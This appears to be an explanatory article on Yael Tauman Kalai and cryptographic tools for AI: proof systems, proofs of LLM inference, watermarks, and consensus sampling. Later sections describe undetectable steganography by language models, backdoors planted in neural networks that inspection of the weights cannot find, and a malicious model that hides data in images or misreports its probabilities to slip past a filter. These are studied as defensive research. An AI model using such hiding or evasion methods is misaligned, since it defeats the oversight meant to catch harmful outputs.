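# Yael Tauman Kalai on the role of cryptography in the age of AI

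## Kalai's talks and what a cryptographic guarantee is

Yael Tauman Kalai is a cryptographer and theoretical computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cryptography used to be about keeping an eavesdropper from reading a secret message, or altering it without the recipient noticing. Much of the field has since turned to protecting computations. Most of Kalai's best-known work asks how a person with a laptop can check the answer from a program that ran on someone else's machine, perhaps for days, without running it again. Since 2023 she has argued that cryptographers should ask a similar question about AI.

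Kalai's first widely used idea, ring signatures, came out of her master's project at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. She invented them in 2001 with Adi Shamir and Ron Rivest. A ring signature lets anyone check that some member of a group signed a message, without revealing which one. The other members don't have to agree or even know. On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023), Kalai recalled finding the invention a bit scary, because it also lets a person sign "Me or you murdered someone" on behalf of two people. Some cryptocurrencies later adopted ring signatures, probably for privacy, she thought. In 2003 she and Shafi Goldwasser, her doctoral adviser at MIT, showed that the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a popular way of removing the back-and-forth from a proof, can yield insecure schemes.

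Delegated computation came next. A powerful party, the prover, does the work and makes a claim about the result, and a weaker party, the verifier, checks the claim using a short certificate that the prover attaches. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Kalai its 2022 Prize in Computing largely for this work. People use the results in cloud computing and blockchains (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2025). Kalai spent about fifteen years at Microsoft Research and became a professor at MIT in 2024.

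### What she has said about AI, and when

Kalai spoke about AI at some length on the December 2023 podcast, while she was still at Microsoft. She said that she, her students and Goldwasser were already thinking about how anyone could trust a large language model, and that it wasn't clear what "trust" would mean. She also said her own research had nothing to do with language models. When the host asked what research might come out of these questions, she answered, "we should talk in a year from now."

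Nine months later, on 27 September 2024, she lectured at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists. Skuse's *Cryptography* describes a tour of proof systems, from the zero-knowledge proofs of 1985 (which reveal nothing except that a claim is true) to today's short certificates. At the press conference, Kalai warned about the threat from quantum computers. Skuse's account does not mention AI. Kalai has also recorded a conversation with Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at UC San Diego, for *Polylogues*, a series from the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

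Kalai made her broadest claim about AI in August 2025, when Woods interviewed her for the industry programme of CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (Woods, 2025, *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*). She said that in the short term it is the job of cryptographers to "ensure the safety of these AI models." She gave two reasons. The field has spent years working out how to check computations done in the cloud, and checking an AI's work looks like a related problem, though she added that the two differ once you dig deeper. She also said that cryptography is useful in "any place where you need adversarial thinking", meaning wherever the designer should assume that something will go wrong or that somebody is trying to make it go wrong.

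That is a lot to claim for one field. In the interview, Kalai gave no example of an AI system that cryptography had made safe, and she said she had "literally no idea" what her own field would look like in future. Her claim is best read as a proposal about who should work on the problem.

Kalai's lectures since then have focused on the technical tools. On 28 August 2025, seventeen days after the interview appeared, she gave the Heidelberg Lecture at the Lindau meeting in economics, as Chiappetta reported in *Daily Recap* (2025). The abstract of *Compressing Proofs Using Cryptography* (Kalai, 2025) describes a short history of proofs in computer science and then a way to shrink them, and doesn't mention AI. Her keynote slot at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, was on 24 June 2026. STOC's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) lists her subject as doubly efficient interactive proofs,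 in which the prover does little more work than the computation itself requires and the verifier does far less. Unlike hers, the other two keynotes that week had machine learning or AI in their titles.

Kalai discusses AI mostly in a podcast and an interview, and the lectures that supply the technical substance leave it out. Two of her colleagues have given talks that seem to connect the two subjects. Goldwasser spoke at MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025) under the title "What Cryptography Can Tell Us about AI". Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also at MIT, argued in an abstract on the site of ICTS (2026), an Indian research centre, that cryptography's definitions and mechanisms can both contribute to trustworthy AI. Kalai may well agree with much of this, but the arguments are Goldwasser's and Vaikuntanathan's.

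The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) lists Kalai among its 21 members, who advise on how to disclose and respond to breaks in cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch in late November 2026, when people online were speculating that AI had cracked encryption. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the group's statements should not be attributed to Kalai.

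### Definition, assumption, reduction

Many security engineers think adversarially, but cryptographers also have a way to turn that thinking into a theorem. They start with a definition, which fixes what the adversary can do and what counts as success. They add a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no efficient method solves a certain mathematical problem. Then they give a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the problem. *Cryptography*, a workshop report by Buchmann, Goldwasser and colleagues, including Kalai, describes the field in similar terms, saying that it uses mathematical models to express what security means and builds on hard problems.

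Encryption from factoring is the standard example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and recovering them from the product seems to be very hard. Michael Rabin published a particularly clean scheme of this kind in 1979. The receiver picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. To send a message, the sender writes it as a number m smaller than N, squares it, divides by N and transmits the remainder:

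c = m² mod N

The receiver, who knows p and q, can find the square roots of c. There are normally four, so practical versions add a convention, omitted here, for telling which one is the message.

In slides hosted by MIT CSAIL, Vaikuntanathan defines security by asking what access the adversary has, what her goals are and what measures her success. Here, the sender chooses m at random, and the adversary, Eve, sees N and c. She may run any program that finishes in a feasible time, and she wins if she finds a number whose square leaves the remainder c when divided by N. The hardness assumption is that nobody can factor N in a feasible time when p and q are large random primes.

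The reduction shows that if Eve can win, anyone can use her to factor N. They pick a random number r, square it and give Eve the remainder after dividing by N. She returns a square root, s. Since r² and s² leave the same remainder, N divides (r − s)(r + s). If N divides neither bracket, one of the secret primes divides r − s, and Euclid's method for finding common factors quickly extracts it from N and r − s.

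For example, let N be 77, which is 7 × 11, and let r be 9. The square of r is 81, which is 4 modulo 77, so Eve receives 4. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. If Eve answers 2, the difference from 9 is 7, a factor of 77. If she answers 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If she answers 9 or 68, the round fails and you try again with a new r. Eve can't avoid the useful answers, because all four roots have the same square modulo 77 and she can't tell which one you started from. Each round therefore works half the time, and the chance that twenty rounds in a row fail is below one in a million. Even if Eve succeeds on only one ciphertext in a thousand, you can still factor N after about two thousand rounds on average.

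The argument doesn't depend on how Eve works. She could be a spy agency with a secret theorem, or a neural network whose workings nobody understands. If she can read the messages, she can factor, so the messages are secure as long as nobody can factor. People call a scheme with this kind of proof provably secure.

(RSA, the much more widely used scheme, is in a slightly weaker position. Anyone who can factor can break RSA, but the textbooks have no proof of the converse, so they treat the hardness of breaking RSA as an assumption of its own.)

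Kalai's certificates have the same structure, except that the adversary is a dishonest prover who wins if the verifier accepts a false claim. Soundness means that this happens only with very small probability. In ordinary mathematics a false claim has no proof, but Kalai accepts a weaker guarantee in order to keep certificates short. On the podcast, she gave the example of convincing someone that Black has a winning strategy from some chess position. The only proof she could think of lists Black's reply to every possible White move, then to every move after that, so its length grows exponentially. Her short certificates for computations like this rely on a hardness assumption, under which a certificate for a false claim may exist but is very hard to find. She calls them "computational proofs".

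### What "provable" leaves open

The theorem about Rabin's scheme is correct, but it is still easy to build an insecure system with the scheme. Suppose the receiver is a server that decrypts whatever arrives and sends back the result. Eve can now run the reduction herself. She squares a random r, submits the remainder, and gets back a square root. After a couple of tries, she factors the key and can read everything from then on. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that Eve only listens. The theorem's definition of success can also be too weak, because it assumes a random message. If Eve knows that the message is either "attack" or "retreat", she can square both and see which one matches.

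The assumption can also be false, and if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, even a careful proof protects nothing. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that an ideal quantum computer could factor efficiently, so the guarantee holds only against adversaries without one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes. Two days earlier, Tangermann (2026) noted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced a break of RSA, so there is no public reason to think that factoring itself has turned out to be easy.

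Some schemes need a new proof as well as a new hard problem. Many reductions run the adversary repeatedly, as the one above does with Eve. Kalai pointed out on the podcast that this can fail against a quantum adversary, because measuring a quantum state destroys it and may make a second run impossible.

Still, a reduction gives a different kind of knowledge from testing. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and an AI model handles all of them safely, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. That's useful if users behave like the sample, but an attacker looks for the prompt that works, and the test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. A reduction covers every attack within the definition, including those nobody has invented yet. Vaikuntanathan's slides describe cryptography as theory-first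 and adversarial, and machine learning as empirical and optimistic.

I don't think the contrast is quite that sharp, because hardness assumptions themselves rest on the kind of evidence that testing provides.

People believe factoring is hard because many capable people have tried and failed. Kalai argued on the podcast that if someone could do it, the economy would probably have crashed already. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, describes the assumptions under public-key encryption as shaky. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, is calmer and argues that confidence should come from schemes withstanding rigorous scrutiny and changing in response to new discoveries. Either way, a reduction helps by concentrating the scrutiny on one public problem. Researchers can spend decades attacking that problem, and every scheme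 with a reduction to it benefits from their failures, so they don't have to start over for each new product.

A cryptographic guarantee starts with a definition, which AI models mostly lack. Kalai made this point in 2023. A person can check a factual answer against a source, but it is unclear what it would mean for a model's answer about the best way to prevent global warming to be correct. "How do we define trust?" she asked, and she didn't have an answer. A reduction can't prove anything about a model until somebody writes down exactly what counts as failure. "This model is trustworthy" is not yet precise enough to prove, but Kalai's certificates can cover a claim like "This output is the result of running this program on this input."

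## Checking that an AI's computation was done correctly

The certificate for a long computation can be short, even though inspecting a few of the steps directly is not enough. If a program runs for a trillion steps, any one of them could be wrong, and someone who inspects only a few will almost certainly miss the error. Cryptographers worked out how to make short certificates in several stages, mostly between 1985 and 1994, which Kalai described to an audience in Heidelberg in 2024.

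Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof in 1985. Instead of reading a finished proof, the verifier asks random questions, and the prover has to answer each one before seeing the next. This turned out to let a verifier with little computing power check claims whose written proofs would be far too long to check. In 1988 Goldwasser and other colleagues added a second prover and kept the two from talking to each other. Skuse reported that Kalai compared the provers to suspects in a crime, who "need to cheat consistently with one another", and said that proofs in this model can be exponentially shorter.

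But a customer of one cloud company doesn't have two provers in separate rooms. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) replace the two provers with a written proof. The prover writes it so redundantly that a false claim leaves errors throughout, and a verifier who reads a few random places will probably find one. The proof can be enormous, and someone has to store it.

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that the prover can keep the proof and send the verifier only a short fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is made with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. The verifier then picks a few places in the proof, and the prover reveals what is there along with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. Two years later Micali removed the need for this back-and-forth. Kalai's slides *Efficient Verification of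 Computation on Untrusted Platforms* credit Kilian and Micali with the first SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument), a short certificate that anyone can check without talking to the prover. However, soundness now holds only against provers with limited computing power.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published around 1990, uses a few random questions in place of a huge amount of work to check a claim about the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts.

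Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1. This is true, since the values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The verifier could easily add these itself, but suppose it wants to check the claim without doing so.

1. The prover sends 4X, which should be what remains of g after summing over y alone. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 0 and 4, add up to 4. Then she picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and gets 4 × 5 = 20. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
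2. The prover sends 5 + 10Y, which should be g(5, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 15, which add up to 20 as required. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and gets 75.
3. The verifier computes g(5, 7) herself. It is 5 + 70 = 75, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. The line 4X no longer passes the first check, so he has to send a different one, say 5X. Two different lines modulo 97 meet in at most one point, so the verifier has at most a 1 in 97 chance of picking a point where they agree. If she picks any other point, the prover must defend another false claim. With the challenge 5, for instance, he has to show that the next sum is 25 when it is really 20. The second round gives him at most another 1 in 97 chance of escaping detection. The verifier then computes g herself and catches any claim that is still false. A false claim therefore passes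 with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round. With 40 variables there are about a trillion terms, but the verifier needs only 40 rounds and one evaluation of g. Replacing 97 with a prime near 2⁶¹ brings the chance of error below one in ten quadrillion, if g is still linear in each variable.

### From a sum to a whole computation

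In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to check a program's computation by checking sums of polynomial values. Their protocol, called GKR, treats the program as a circuit, with the output at the top, the input at the bottom, and layers of addition and multiplication gates in between. Each gate combines two values from the layer below.

Number the layers from the top and write Vᵢ(z) for the value of gate z in layer i. Then

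Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, a, b) · (Vᵢ₊₁(a) + Vᵢ₊₁(b)) + multᵢ(z, a, b) · Vᵢ₊₁(a) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the layer below. The function addᵢ is 1 if gate z adds a and b, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. If you write the gate numbers in binary and extend these functions to polynomials, the right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 inputs, which sum-check can handle.

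The prover starts with a claim about the output. Sum-check reduces it to a claim about the layer below at two random points, and the verifier asks one more random question to reduce the two points to one. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, which the verifier already has. A prover who lies about the output has to lie about each layer below it and eventually contradicts the input.

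*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) restates how much work the prover and verifier must do. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit, while the verifier's grows with the sum of the input length and the number of layers, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. For a circuit with a billion gates, that logarithm is about 30. The circuit has to be shallow, with wiring that a short rule can describe. Neural networks meet these requirements fairly well because they mostly repeat the same matrix multiplications over a modest number of layers.

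Long computations that can't be split into shallow layers are harder to check. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, including Kalai, 2026) gives a protocol for computations that use little memory but may run for around n^(log n) steps on an input of length n. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n, but the verifier's time remains a fixed power of n. The construction is also much simpler than earlier ones. The paper was submitted on 19 June 2026, five days before Kalai's STOC keynote. It would have suited the keynote, but STOC's programme gives the abstract only as "TBA", so what she added there is not on record.

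### Removing the conversation

Interaction is inconvenient in practice because a prover who wants to convince a million people would have to hold a million conversations. But the verifier in sum-check mostly picks random numbers, and in 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way for the prover to generate these numbers without being free to choose them. The prover feeds everything sent so far into a hash function and uses the result as the next challenge, and anyone can repeat this calculation later. In the example above, he would hash the claimed sum 4 together with the line 4X, and use the remainder modulo 97 in place of the verifier's 5.

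The prover can't pick a convenient challenge, because changing the message changes the hash, but he can try many messages. A cheater working modulo 97 could try different lines that fit his false sum until the hash produced a challenge he could pass, so practical systems draw their challenges from far larger sets.

In 2024, Kalai called the method's security "still our million-dollar question". Cryptographers can prove the method secure if they treat the hash function as truly random, but a real hash function is a short public program. Her 2003 paper with Goldwasser had shown that the method can fail. She told the Heidelberg audience that it is secure in practice, that the known counterexamples were "very contrived", and that slightly stronger conditions restore security.

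Four months later, in *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) agreed with her that researchers had designed the earlier counterexamples to fail. They instead attacked a standard and popular system that uses GKR, and showed that a prover can get the verifier to accept a certificate for a false statement.

Kalai's description was right when she gave it but out of date by the end of January. Responses to the new result differed mainly in tone. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, wrote in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that the idealised models behind such security proofs are "bogus" and can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a blog post, called the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and predicted that no real-world break would follow. Both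 views are reasonable. Nobody has to abandon every deployed system, but anyone who claims that "in practice, it's secure" now has to justify the claim for each system.

Kalai's slides list a theorem that Fiat–Shamir is secure for GKR itself under standard hardness assumptions. This doesn't contradict the attack, because the theorem relies on a suitable choice of hash function, and the attacked system adds hidden inputs to the basic protocol. Hidden inputs matter for AI because a company may want to prove something about a model without publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Kalai ends the slides by calling certificates for all claims of this kind (SNARGs for NP) the "grand challenge". A paper in the *STOC '26* proceedings builds them from a 2024 construction that Kalai co-wrote, but only under a new assumption about how hard certain mathematical facts are to prove.

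### Proving what a language model computed

When you send a question to a hosted language model, you can't tell which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. A proof of inference rules this out. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that the committed weights produced that output from the user's prompt. If an outside evaluator has tested the committed model, users can also confirm that they are talking to that same model.

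Such proofs were very slow until recently. *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number roughly indicates its size.) *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster system based on sum-check and GKR. On a single graphics processor, that system proves 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, though each token uses only about 16 billion of them.

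| System and model | Parameters | Tokens per sequence | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 23 milliseconds |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 16,384 | 24 milliseconds |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 30 milliseconds |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | 1,024 | 9 milliseconds |

These times come from different processors, and the FlashProve figure is for batches of 24, so they aren't directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the model's top choice after a 1,024-token window, while Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices among possible words. Solberg, whose company makes Sable, puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its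 provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. That is too much for every chat message but perhaps acceptable for an audit or a high-stakes decision.

Some checks require less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* records the model's internal values and reveals only those along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but this spot check can miss a small change outside that path.

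Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Its proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that around 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Its security analysis treats the hash function as random, an idealisation that Green complained about. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes.

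Language models normally use rounded decimals, and their sum can change with the order in which a processor adds them. A proof needs one exact answer, so Solberg replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The constraints must also rule out false matches between whole numbers. In the small example, 4 and 101 are equal modulo 97, and a prover could exploit such a coincidence to pass off a different computation as the right one. Sable works modulo a prime of about two billion and includes bounds that prevent this.

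On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, the whole-number version of Qwen3-32B that Sable can prove gets 92.2% right, against 93.9% for the original. Sable could issue a valid proof for each of the roughly 100 answers this version gets wrong, because a proof establishes that the model computed the answer, not that the answer is correct.

### When nobody can write down the program

Kalai raised this difficulty in her 2025 interview with Woods. Someone who hands a computation to the cloud knows what they want to compute. A bank that sends out its payroll program, for example, wants that program run correctly. With AI, she said, she doesn't know how the model should do the computation: "I just want an answer." A proof of inference treats the neural network as the program the user wants run, but the user wants an answer to a question, such as whether a contract is sound.

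One reply is to train models to prove their answers. Goldwasser and three colleagues call these self-proving models. Suppose you ask for the greatest common divisor of 105 and 84. A model can answer 21 and add that 105 − 84 = 21. You check that 21 divides both numbers, and since any common divisor must also divide their difference, no larger one exists. You don't need to know how the model works, and unlike a proof of inference, the guarantee protects you even from a malicious model. But it covers only questions for which somebody has already defined a correct answer and a way to prove it, and a model may fail to prove some of its correct answers.

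A second reply uses a weaker, statistical definition of correctness. In the January 2026 talk *From Learning Theory to Cryptography*, Shafer (2026) described interactive proofs for delegating data collection and AI training to an untrusted party. The verifier wants to know whether the resulting predictor is good without repeating the training. About 400 fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate its error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the model is. Finding out whether the trainer could have delivered a much better predictor is harder, and a prover can help with that. But somebody still has to supply correct labels, and a low average error rate doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

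In the third reply, the AI itself is the prover. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) reports that cryptographers at a July 2026 workshop in Berkeley discussed AI agents that interact with each other to convince a human verifier. An older proposal of this kind is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a human judges. It assumes that the models are equally able and that one is truthful.

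*How to Avoid Debate*, Kalai's paper with Liyan Chen and Zoe Xi, tries to use only one prover. It is the closest she has come to carrying out her 2025 proposal. Chen and colleagues describe a task as an ordinary computation that can also consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions and might be a human expert. Ordinary interactive proofs do not work here because sum-check needs a polynomial for every step, and nobody has one for human judgment.

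In the simplest version, the prover writes down every question to the expert and every answer, then commits to the list with a hash. He proves that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right. The verifier picks some entries at random and checks them with the real expert. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 500 random checks will miss every false one less than 1% of the time, however long the list is.

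The protocol works only if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the answers can't change the result. Some such condition is needed, because other researchers have proved that no such protocol exists for all computations. The paper argues that robustness is natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes anyway, and you can ask several people and take the majority answer.

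That works for a verdict that depends on an overall tally, but it doesn't work well for the paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad clause among a thousand changes the verdict, and asking more people doesn't help much. If a panel judges each clause by majority vote, changing half of one panel's answers can flip the result, and those are only one in 2,000 of all the answers. The verifier would need thousands of checks, more than the thousand it takes to read the whole contract.

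The paper also covers computations that consult a database, such as the web, when robustness isn't required. The verifier then needs only one query, but it must query a special polynomial encoding of the database. Answering that query generally requires processing all of the data, so someone the verifier trusts would have to do this.

Both protocols assume the oracle's answers are correct. If experts can't tell whether an answer is right, as with Kalai's 2023 question about the best way to prevent global warming, checking with them shows only that the model has predicted their opinions.

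## Tracing AI output and limiting harm that inspection misses

A certificate for a computation isn't much use to someone who later finds the output as a paragraph in an email or a picture on a website. They usually want to know the output's provenance, meaning which person or model produced it.

Digital signatures are the older tool for this. An author computes a signature from the content with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Changing even one bit of the content makes the check fail. Lemm (2025) wrote in *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that at the 2025 Lindau meeting, the economist Paul Romer urged his colleagues to sign their work, partly because chatbots might misreport it. But a signature is separate from the content, so it is lost when someone copies the text or takes a screenshot.

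A watermark is part of the content itself. Language models normally pick each word partly at random. To add a watermark, the provider instead computes those random choices with a secret key, in a way that looks random to anyone without it. Kalai described the underlying trick in a 2024 remark about encryption, quoted by Skuse, when she said that cryptographers "use hardness and pretend that it's randomness". Anyone with the key can recompute the choices and count how often the text matches them. If ordinary text matches half the time, it would match in at least 130 places out of 200 less than once in 50,000 times.

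A missing watermark says little about where a text came from. The text may come from a person, from a model that adds no watermark, or from a model that does but whose output somebody has edited. Finding a watermark is better evidence, but anyone who holds the key to a simple scheme like this one can also forge the mark. Fairoze (2026), in the Berkeley dissertation *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, constructs the first watermark for language models that is both publicly detectable and unforgeable.

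Kalai doesn't seem to have said anything in public about watermarks. She helps to organise MIT's ML and cryptography reading group, which has hosted a survey talk on them. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, without Kalai, taught the related spring course, MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), which scheduled two lectures on watermarks. In 2023 Kalai asked where a model's training data comes from, but that question doesn't concern tracing the model's output. At Lindau she said she wanted certificates that would let a user's device put "a red X" on a wrong answer, but these would check whether the answer was correct, regardless of who wrote it.

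### Why inspection can fail

People with bad intentions can also use the mathematics behind watermarks. A hidden pattern that identifies text or a picture as a model's output could instead carry a stolen credit card number, and the content would look just as innocent. Hiding a message in ordinary content is called steganography. In 2024, Or Zamir, a cryptographer at Tel Aviv University, showed that a language model can do this so well that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the result from ordinary output. An inspector who could tell them apart could also tell the key's pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even a superintelligent inspector would fail unless it could break that assumption.

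*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), by Yael Kalai, her husband Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and Zamir, starts from this problem. The paper also raises the risk of hidden flaws in code. NIST, the American standards agency, once approved a random-number generator that looked like the most elegant design available, and years later it came out that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor. In a November 2025 talk on the paper, Adam Kalai said that finding such flaws is "undecidable". That is true, but it proves less than the steganography result, because it means only that no program can classify every piece of code correctly. A reviewer may still catch most planted flaws, or may refuse any code that comes without a proof of safety.

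Access to the model's weights may not solve the problem either. In October 2025 Greg Gluch, a researcher at Berkeley, told Kalai's reading group that filters that treat a model as a black box can't by themselves make it safe. In the abstract of *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch cites this as a reason to give auditors the weights. A week later Neekon Vafa of MIT told the group how a malicious trainer could plant, in a large class of neural networks, a backdoor that even someone with all the weights couldn't detect.

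Kalai brought up AI during her Lindau lecture, although the abstract doesn't mention it. Lemm reports that she was "actually terrified" because nobody knows how to verify that AI is safe. She told journalists afterwards that people should treat it as "an adversarial entity" in case it behaves maliciously. Eleven weeks later, she and her co-authors published a method that treats AI as an adversary.

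### Consensus sampling

The method runs several models on the same prompt and returns an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. This relies on being able to calculate how likely a model was to produce a given text. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Human authors can't do the equivalent. As Adam Kalai pointed out, people shown a cat picture can't work out how likely they were to draw that exact picture.

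The operator has k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models to assume are safe, without knowing which. The second, R, is the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.

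If the rule rejects y, a new round begins. After R rejections the algorithm abstains, meaning that it returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs. Outputs a and b are harmless, and u is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are safe and model 3 is malicious. Let s be 2 and R be 5.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of drawing it | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a round returns it |
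|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 33.3% | 60% | 20% |
| b | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.1 | 36.6% | 68% | 24.95% |
| u | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 30.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If you picked a model at random and used its answer, you would get u about 30% of the time. The rule accepts u only about once in every 300 times it comes up, because two of the models hardly ever produce it. Each round returns an answer 45% of the time, so all five rounds fail about 5% of the time. Overall, the algorithm returns u 0.21% of the time.

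The general guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all k probabilities, and the rule divides by this number, so the chance that a round returns y is the average of the s smallest probabilities. That average is at most the average probability that the s safest models give y. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance of a round returning something unsafe is at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average, which in the example is 5 × 0.1%, or 0.5%.

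Nobody has to say which outputs are unsafe, because the argument works for any set of them. It also needs no hardness assumption, so more computing power doesn't help the malicious model. (Anastasiia Struss corrected a mistake in the proof, and the current version of the paper thanks her for it.)

A second theorem limits how often the algorithm abstains, provided that most of the models are safe and the safe models overlap. The overlap of models 1 and 2 is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which is 0.4 + 0.399 + 0.001 = 0.8. With three models, one of them malicious, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R. In this example the limit is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, whatever model 3 does.

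All of this assumes that the reported probabilities are accurate. If model 3 produced u 90% of the time but reported a probability of 0.001, the rule would accept u whenever it came up, and the risk would again be at least 30%. An operator can prevent this by drawing the output directly from the reported probabilities. For a model on someone else's machine, a proof of inference might prevent it too.

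### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random strings of 64 bits, with no language model involved. One safe source flipped fair coins, and the other produced 1s 52% of the time. The malicious source also flipped fair coins, except at 1 to 16 secret positions, which it fixed to spell out a message. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length at each value of R from 1 to 5. A one-bit message is nearly impossible to suppress, since a fair coin matches it half the time. A 16-bit message appears by chance in only one string in 65,536, so with R at 5 the theorem limits the risk to roughly 1 in 13,000. Consistent with the theory, the algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly and abstained less as R grew.

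The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image-generation model. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its picture. The doctored pictures looked normal, but a decoder with the key recovered the number from all 150 of them. Consensus sampling never returned a doctored picture, while picking a source at random would return one a third of the time.

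| R | Abstentions in 30 prompts | Abstention rate | Rate the formula predicts | Doctored pictures returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 37% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 23% | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 13% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 6% | 0 |

The predictions come from the acceptance rule. An ordinary picture has the same probability under two of the sources and zero probability under the third, so the rule accepts it three times in four. Two thirds of draws are ordinary pictures, so half of all rounds succeed, which means the zero at R = 4 was slightly lucky.

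This was an easy test, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the malicious source always produced the same picture, one the others would almost never produce. With only 30 prompts, seeing no failures is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 12%.

### When the guarantee is worth having

Real models may overlap very little. For example, two safe models might differ only in style. If a text has 100 places with two equally good wordings, and one model picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time, their overlap is 80% for a single choice but about 4% over 100 independent choices. With a third, malicious model in the group, bringing the limit on abstention below 5% takes about 135 rounds, and the limit on risk grows to 135 times the risk of the safe models.

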